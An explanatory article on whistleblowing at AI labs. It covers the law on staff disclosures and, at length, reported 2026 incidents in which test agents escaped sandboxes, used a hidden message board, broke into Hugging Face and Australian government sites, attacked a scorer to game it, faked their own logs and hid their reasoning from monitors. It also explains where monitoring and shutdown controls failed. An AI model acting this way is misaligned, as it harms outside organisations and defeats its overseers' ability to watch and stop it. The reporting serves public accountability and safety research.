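# Whistleblowing at AI labs over unsafe internal use of models

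## What counts as whistleblowing at an AI lab?

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at their organisation to someone who could act on it. The recipient may be inside the organisation, like a manager or the board, or outside it, like a regulator, a reporter or the public. Lawyers call the report a disclosure. Whistleblower laws exist mainly to forbid retaliation for a disclosure, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats or any other punishment.

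AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their staff often learn of a dangerous model long before anyone else, and in 2026 a number of them spoke up. Whether that makes them whistleblowers is often disputed. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that when internal documents reach the press, technology companies sometimes dismiss the source as a disgruntled employee. Under the statutes, though, whistleblower status mostly depends on what the worker believed, what grounds they had for believing it, and whom they told.

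### Five ways of speaking out

Press coverage uses the one word for at least five different acts.

An internal complaint stays within the company. For example, two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring of new models being tested, months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the start-up Hugging Face. A report to a regulator goes to a public body with its own powers. In 2024, during the dispute over OpenAI's exit contracts, lawyers for current and former staff wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, arguing that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke securities rules.

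A leak is a disclosure to a journalist, usually an anonymous one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. The same concern can take several of these forms. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times story, recounts how the emails about monitoring began as an internal complaint and became a leak when the Times saw them and spoke to workers who had no permission to talk. The law treats each step separately, so it may protect a worker who sends such an email but not one who shows it to a reporter.

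In a public resignation, the worker leaves and says why. The worker need not reveal anything confidential, since much of the statement's credibility comes from what the person gave up. Some remain critics for years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads a research nonprofit, told the Times that his old employer seemed to have "very bad security". An open letter puts many names under a shared demand, and two from AI lab employees made their case without relying on secrets. Current and former employees signed the first in 2024, asking for a "right to warn" about AI. The second, a 2026 statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, according to a 2026 post on the PyTorchKR forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means to deliberately pace automated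 AI development.

American law treats these acts very unequally. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the central case for whistleblower statutes as an employee who notices the employer breaking the law and tells the authorities. No general federal statute protects private-sector workers who do this. Congress has legislated industry by industry, for railways and food processing among others, and has left the rest to the states. California matters most for AI because most of the leading labs have their headquarters there. Its general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or within the company.

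If it concerns a breach of law, a report to a regulator is usually a protected disclosure, and so is an internal complaint in California. A leak to the press is not usually protected. Nor is a resignation statement or an open letter, unless it repeats a report that the worker has also made through a protected route. Similarly, since 2016 a federal act has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but that immunity does not extend to disclosures to journalists.

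### What the companies do with models before release

Much of what has alarmed staff concerns internal use, which means running a model inside the company that built it, for research, testing, coding or training other models, whether or not the company ever releases it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts only systems available solely within the company that built them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts models already on sale that staff run with stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The wider definition suits the subject better because employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The refusals customers get are weak evidence of how these versions behave.

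Testing for dangerous skills is one ordinary example. Anthropic gave a helpful-only version of its model Claude Mythos Preview to participants in a trial on virology protocols, and compared them with people who had an older model and people who had none. To learn the most harmful things a model can do, testers have to remove its safeguards, which makes the test hazardous. They therefore run many such tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from the internet and other systems.

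Most internal use is more routine. Staff hand work to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents write code, fix broken infrastructure and run experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation in mid-August; before June, agents had done less work than humans. By November the ratio was 5.7, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). At Anthropic, the company's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the codebase.

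Models also help train other models. They generate and filter a successor's training text, and they supply the reward signal, a score for how well a model in training has done. Pistillo and colleagues fear that a model with bad aims could pass them on to a more capable successor this way, and that the successor could do the same in turn. This is a hypothesis, but models already have the access it assumes.

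Monitoring means people or software checking what a model does, while it runs or afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the fullest public figures, which come from Anthropic. At Anthropic, software screens every agent action before it takes effect. In August 2026 it assessed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people look at no more than one record in a million. Whether that is too few depends on how good the software is. In March 2026 a tester from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

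Each company also publishes a safety framework, its own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. These rules sometimes restrict how a company uses its models. In August 2026, OpenAI confined its model Astra to higher-security research environments because of early signs that it might have "critical" hacking ability under the framework. Outsiders can read a framework but have few means of checking whether the people running tests follow it. Transformer suggests that whistleblowers are probably the only way for the public to find out.

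### Why outsiders see so little

When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces none of this evidence, and that outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before a drug goes on sale.

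The unobserved period can last months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later. Delaney and colleagues think the period has shortened since GPT-4, though its exact length is often unknown. For GPT-5, the only firm figure is that outside testers had access for three weeks, and staff may well have had it longer.

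Several people expect the gap to widen again. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that as AI research speeds up, releasing its best model will bring a leading lab less profit and more trouble. He wants a law against using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for 90 days (*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, 2026). Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but according to Mills, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models.

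Most outside checks come shortly before release, through the same kind of remote interface that a customer would use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such tests can miss problems that appear in daily work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case, in which the company let some staff use a model trained for long-running tasks. They encountered new types of failure that its existing pre-release evaluations had not caught, and the company paused access. Employees saw those failures first, and nobody outside would have known of them if the company had kept quiet.

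AI companies have begun to give outsiders deeper access, but on the companies' terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. Each company could redact information about itself and, until it had approved the use of that information, could withdraw silently for any reason. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could speed up other developers, is reasonable, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers still have to take much of the support for those conclusions on trust.

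By September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host evaluators with employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two on-site assessments up to then as modest. One person spent three weeks at Anthropic, and the assessment at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack, lasted six days. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential, omit the underlying test data and are not independently verified. Otherwise, outsiders tend to learn of problems when they affect someone else's property. In September 2026, for example, evidence emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed (Fortune, 2026).

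### A danger that may break no law

Whistleblowing usually concerns something that has already happened. An accountant, for example, might find false invoices that prove a fraud forbidden by statute. A worker who is worried about an AI model tends to have weaker evidence, such as a test result, a gap in the monitoring or an educated guess about what the next model will be able to do. The harm may never happen, or it may come from a later model or another company's model.

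Some US laws protect warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public as well as reports of breaches. Illinois has such a law, which covers every employee in the state. Even this test may be hard to meet, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), because the nature and timing of the risks from powerful AI are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about them. One proposal would cover far more people by protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. But LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and could put instructions for dangerous uses into the wrong hands.

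California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, has the opposite fault. LawAI describes a hypothetical lab whose tests show that a model, with a little coaxing, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The lab releases the model anyway, and a tester tells the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect the tester unless the release broke a law or regulation. SB 53 narrows this gap for some staff and some risks.

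The incidents of 2026 have made part of the problem less speculative. Since the Hugging Face attack, a complaint about unwatched tests describes a type of accident that has already had a victim, not just something that might go wrong. This helps specific warnings most, but much of what lab employees tell reporters is not specific. The people who spoke to Mills said that some internal models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests and that executives would choose profit over safety, and some said that companies should stop training new models altogether. The claim about containment reports a danger that someone could check. The call to stop training is an opinion about AI risk, and so is the claim about profit unless there is further evidence.

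None of these remarks reports a breach of law, as an employee would by telling the state, for example, that the company had lied to it about a safety test. An unsafe practice can also be illegal, because SB 53 requires the companies it covers to follow the plans they publish. A lab that promises to monitor its tests and then doesn't may have broken the law as well as run a risk. Nearly all whistleblower statutes protect workers who report a breach of law, and some protect those who report a danger. Workers who offer only an opinion, however well informed, can expect little protection from any of them.

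## What did OpenAI staff warn about before the 2026 Hugging Face break-in?

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. OpenAI ran the tests to find out how capable the models were and to make them secure. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said no new safeguards followed. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, happened in July.

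The New York Times published the exchange on 29 September 2026, in the article that DT Next reprinted. Its reporters had seen the messages, so there is little reason to doubt that they exist. The Times dated them only to "months before" and did not name the employees, the executives who replied or the models concerned. Its sources said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The sources were describing how OpenAI handled security in general, so the emails may have gone to someone else. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

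Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised "a need to move faster". He also said OpenAI had slowed some AI development. In the remarks the Times printed, he did not dispute the emails or explain the executives' answer.

Two employees told the Times that the emails were among many concerns workers had raised over months about the testing of models. Workers had also asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety, they said, and each time the company brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly. Some outsiders said on the record that they had been treated similarly. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that its researchers had found a way into the company's systems, and Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" that they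 had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a nonprofit's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT stalled until one of its researchers contacted friends at OpenAI. These cases concern ordinary software bugs, so they support the staff's account of the company's attitude more than their specific complaint about tests.

### Warning signs between May and July

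OpenAI had its own evidence that agents were getting around its restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, in May and June the company began training several research models that it did not plan to release. For many of the training exercises, it had switched off internet access and communication between agents. But the agents left notes for each other on a shared internal server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet.

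An internal OpenAI team saw an agent doing both things in late May. That observation, or at least its significance, did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI had another chance to act on 27 June, when, according to its technical report, a security tool raised an alert about odd network activity. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and it ran for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. Responders then found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. The responders took it offline, closed the gaps they knew about and brought up a rebuilt version. Hacking tests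 resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI says that even at this point the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although the responders had identified it on 27 June. By early July, people in at least two parts of the company had seen the behaviour that would drive the attack, but the people with the authority to act on it did not have the full picture. The information had come from routine alerts and observation, not from whistleblowing.

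OpenAI had also seen that a newer model, trained for long-running tasks, often kept trying when it hit a restriction and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. OpenAI described this change in a post published the same week as its first statement on the attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack arose from a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop customers from using its products for hacking, or the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that restrain the models it sells.

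The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to the public, and an internal research model of comparable scale that only a small number of staff used. The internal model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model", and a week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

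From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to the technical report. They obtained credentials for its production systems and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole operation. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and did not yet know whose agents they were.

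On 17 July, OpenAI did not yet know that agents from its own tests were behind the Hugging Face break-in, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. Two days later, OpenAI's security software flagged suspicious activity on its own network, where agents from the tests had been gaining more and more control. Investigators connected the two cases on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. By then, twelve days had passed since agents in the tests regained internet access, and a week since the worst of the attack.

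OpenAI's July statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal and said they had gone to extreme lengths to find solutions to the test. The August report adds some reasons for this behavior. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work on a task. In a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent as training went on. Some attempts had succeeded and earned a reward, which would have reinforced the behavior.

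### What the outside investigators could see

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, published their own account on the same day as OpenAI. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's technical report was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

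METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and that about 1,200 of them found and used the message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent directed much of the work, and the investigators estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

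The investigators' account of the motive differed from OpenAI's July statement. Within hours the agents had worked out a general way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and that stealing the answer key was a lesser aim. OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents expected, so the attack did not raise their scores.

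Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contain entries that agents had faked, all of them small trials. This is relevant to the employees' complaint because anyone monitoring a test relies on such records. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its monitors read. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, adds that agents rarely seemed to aim at deceiving people and that their target was almost always the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

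OpenAI gave the team access to unredacted transcripts, and the team praised its openness. OpenAI also set the dates and questions that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It also admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

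The larger gap is that the outside team's agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The team therefore established what the agents did, but the public has only OpenAI's account and the Times's sources on why nobody was watching the agents and who had asked for someone to watch them.

### Four failures of control

The sandbox was the first control to fail. OpenAI had tested it and believed it was sound. But the agents needed a way to install software, and the server that provided it was also connected to the internet and shared between agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart. When agents found unknown flaws in that server, no second barrier was strong enough to contain them. OpenAI concluded that it should not treat any single control as fully reliable. It has since begun to put independent layers of blocking around high-risk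 work, so that one failure is not enough to let agents escape.

The lack of monitoring is the failure that most closely matches the emails. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning as it works and flags signs of misconduct. Before the attack, it ran this software on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the system it had in place by August would have caught the early activity and called in the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

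That estimate deserves some caution, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, and the software it had in June might have done worse. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a harsher commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that reasonable monitoring, including the kind OpenAI already used for its customers, would have caught the attack, and that the rise in misbehaviour during training was "not that hidden". OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which a model of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability or higher uses tools, which is much what the two employees seem to have wanted months earlier.

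Slow response was a separate fault, since someone investigated the 27 June alert and let the test continue. In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who could stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff now had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false, and otherwise they should pause the activity.

Less than a month later, on 20 September, OpenAI was training a model to find obscure information without using the internet. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* that the model was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It found a gap in the network restrictions and put questions to a public chatbot. NDTV Profit reports in *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* that it first asked a simple question about France, then made 18 requests for help with its task.

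This time the monitoring software quickly raised the alarm, about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not trigger, and staff did not stop the run by hand until about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's later review found some reasons for confusion. The software had rated some similar cases less severe than it should have, and in others reviewers had assumed that an agent that failed to get its answer had also failed to get out. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that the company had strengthened its security after the Hugging Face attack but that the upgrades proved insufficient.

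The last failure was in telling the people affected. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took much longer to tell Australia. On 18 June, OpenAI was testing an internal model on research questions, including how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model got past blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved internal files. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that agents also gathered data from three other Australian public bodies, though in at least one case the data was apparently all public already. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been opened.

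OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August, while reviewing old tests for other victims of its agents. It emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after the discovery. The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Services Australia took another five days to alert the national cyber security authorities. OpenAI said it spent the month before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

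The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the notification unacceptable, and his government set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he said the company had learned that it is better to inform people early, "even with partial information". He also said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. There is some evidence that its practice has changed. A week before the hearing, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

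The delay also shows that an unwatched test can go unexamined for weeks. The Medicare breach happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI might never have found it if that attack had not prompted the company to look back.

### Two pauses and a very large number

OpenAI stopped some of its work after each of the two escapes. After the July escape, it paused part of the training of the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to security and safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. In September it paused all training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. OpenAI said its safety case for the September run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It said it would not resume training the model from that run.

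On 28 September the company also announced that it would hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Times attributes this to security concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that the model had failed its safety evaluations. Both may be true, since researchers run the evaluations. If the Times is right, staff concerns led OpenAI to delay a release, whereas staff objections earlier in the year had not changed its testing. By September, though, the company also had to answer to governments and the press.

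By this time it was hard for outsiders to tell how many such incidents there had been. The Times counted about a dozen in which OpenAI's systems had hacked organisations, tried to, or misbehaved in other ways without being told to. OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem, from creating message boards to hijacking websites.

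Those figures count different things, and the last needs the most qualification. It comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts, as well as tests in which the company deliberately provoked a model to misbehave. Most of the cases so far caused no known real-world harm. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misconduct yields a large total. For example, Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where Anthropic had made the task impossible to finish any other way. But sources also told Mills that the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands, and that many of the cases were not yet public.

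No team of people could read that many records as they came in. A company that doesn't monitor a class of tests will have to reconstruct afterwards what its agents did. OpenAI expects its review to take several months.

### "Rogue AI" or a badly run test

The Times wrote that OpenAI's technology "went rogue", and many headlines used similar words. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the company, rejects the term because, in his view, it shifts blame from the company to its software. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), he writes that "so-called rogue agents" do what their makers programmed them to do, and he wants OpenAI's management replaced. Dubach makes a milder version of the point in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. He counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions over four and a half days but says they do not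 amount to a rogue AI, and he asks readers to distinguish what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed.

OpenAI's technical report calls the attack an "outlier scenario", and sources told Mills that some people at the company regard it as a one-off. There is good support for this view. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks, a lot of time and no filters, and everything they did began as an attempt to pass the test. When the company later reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold.

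The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they did not simply misunderstand their instructions. Several noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others left the message board because they judged the activity there unethical. Some gave up on their own tasks to help the group, and a few risked failing theirs to gather information for the rest. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which she wrote in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot" in its post from the same month, which blames missing safeguards.

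The strange conditions of ExploitGym cannot explain the other cases either, because neither involved a hacking test. The model that broke into the Medicare site had an ordinary question about public spending, and the one that escaped in September had a search task, under the tighter controls introduced after July. Both were still trying to answer the question OpenAI had set. So there is little evidence that these models pursued aims of their own, and a good deal of evidence that they will break rules to finish a task, sometimes after identifying the rule in their own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had criticised OpenAI's security to the Times, also blamed "sloppy" training for this tendency and thought other AI companies were not much better.

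### What the emails did and did not foresee

The two employees were right on their central point, that OpenAI was not watching its models properly during tests. OpenAI has since confirmed that its best monitoring software was not running on the tests that led to the attack. Executives had given the release date as the reason to press on.

In the emails, as the Times describes them, staff did not predict a break-in at another company. Nor did they mention agents secretly cooperating, a weakness in the sandbox, or alarms that staff would see and ignore. They complained of a danger rather than a breach of law, which may matter a good deal for any legal protection the emails carry.

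The workers' warnings may not have concerned the models involved in the break-in. The executives defended the pace of testing by pointing to a release, but the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI also began training the prototype only in May or June, and the emails may be older. The two workers could have been writing about GPT-5.6, an earlier model, or testing in general. If so, they had found a weakness in how the company ran tests, and it recurred in testing they had not been looking at.

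It is unclear whether heeding the warnings would have prevented the attack. More than a day's notice would have given the security team a real chance to stop the tests before agents reached Hugging Face. But on 27 June the team received an alert, investigated it and let the test continue, and in September it took two and a half hours to end a run that software had flagged within minutes. To prevent the attack, better monitoring would also have needed somebody willing and able to halt a test, and an executive who wanted the tests finished on time might not have provided such a person.

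Employees at a company of OpenAI's size must raise many worries, and reporters tend to write about the ones that prove correct, so the emails are not evidence that OpenAI's staff are generally good at predicting accidents. The executives can still be faulted because they had a specific complaint about a gap they could have checked and, by the workers' account, responded with a deadline.

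## Which other internal practices have alarmed staff?

Besides unmonitored tests, people close to AI companies have objected to reliance on models that may be beyond anyone's control, weak protection of the models, rushed safety tests, broken safety promises and silence about incidents. Another problem, test environments that were accidentally connected to the internet, came to light mainly because a company looked for it. The evidence for some of these cases is a company's own admission, and for others it is remarks by unnamed people. Only some of the cases involve a broken rule, which is the kind of complaint the law protects best.

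### Models that staff doubt they can control

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their best models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and said that rapid gains in reasoning had made these models hard and perhaps impossible to control in internal tests. Researchers had not found a technical solution. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

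The sources partly blame reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and earns a reward for passing a check. A more capable model also gets better at passing the check dishonestly, for example by getting round a safety restriction. The sources also feared losing the main way to catch this behaviour, which is reading the model's written reasoning. The most advanced internal models write down less of their reasoning, and some have hidden it entirely or given the people checking a cover story.

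One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders limited access through products for business, science or mathematics. This would at least keep the models away from criminals, but Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use carry risks too. The Hugging Face attack supports those warnings, because OpenAI had never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

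Anthropic's spokesperson conceded much of this, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the remarks Mills printed, neither spokesperson disputed the sources' description of the models.

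Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Mills named none of these employees and printed no executive's answer to the charge about profit. The story's two dozen sources make it hard to dismiss the concern as the view of a few malcontents, but they are less helpful on the facts because the story does not identify the tests in which control failed. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly.

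Some insiders have said similar things under their own names. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the first stage of model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to NDTV Profit's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026), Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but had persuaded themselves that a less careful rival would go ahead if they stopped. Other researchers had left with such warnings before, but this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Anthropic's alignment lead, whose job is to make models act as people intend, wrote that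 month that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak was among the more outspoken people worried that humans could not properly monitor the company's Astra model. Korbak's colleague Mikita Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and wanted the whole industry to avoid "neuralese", which is model reasoning in a form people cannot read. Another colleague, Jasmine Wang, guessed that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* made up 8 to 10% of all staff at the leading labs. That is a large share for a public petition, though people may sign for many reasons.

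Independent evidence exists for the behaviour, though not for the forecasts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents escaped from sandboxes, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results and in some cases tried to cover their tracks. But METR collected these cases in early 2026, so they don't show whether the newest models can be controlled. Security experts told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic. Oversight would address many of the employees' specific complaints, but it would not satisfy those who think training itself should stop, because they object to a danger that no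 current rule covers.

### Test environments with a way out

Anthropic itself published the fullest record of a badly sealed test environment, and there is no public sign that an employee had complained first. When OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for signs that its model Claude had reached the internet. It found three incidents within two days. On 27 July it told its testing partner and the affected organisations, though it had yet to reach one of them. The other two had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

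All three happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it collected there to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model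 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

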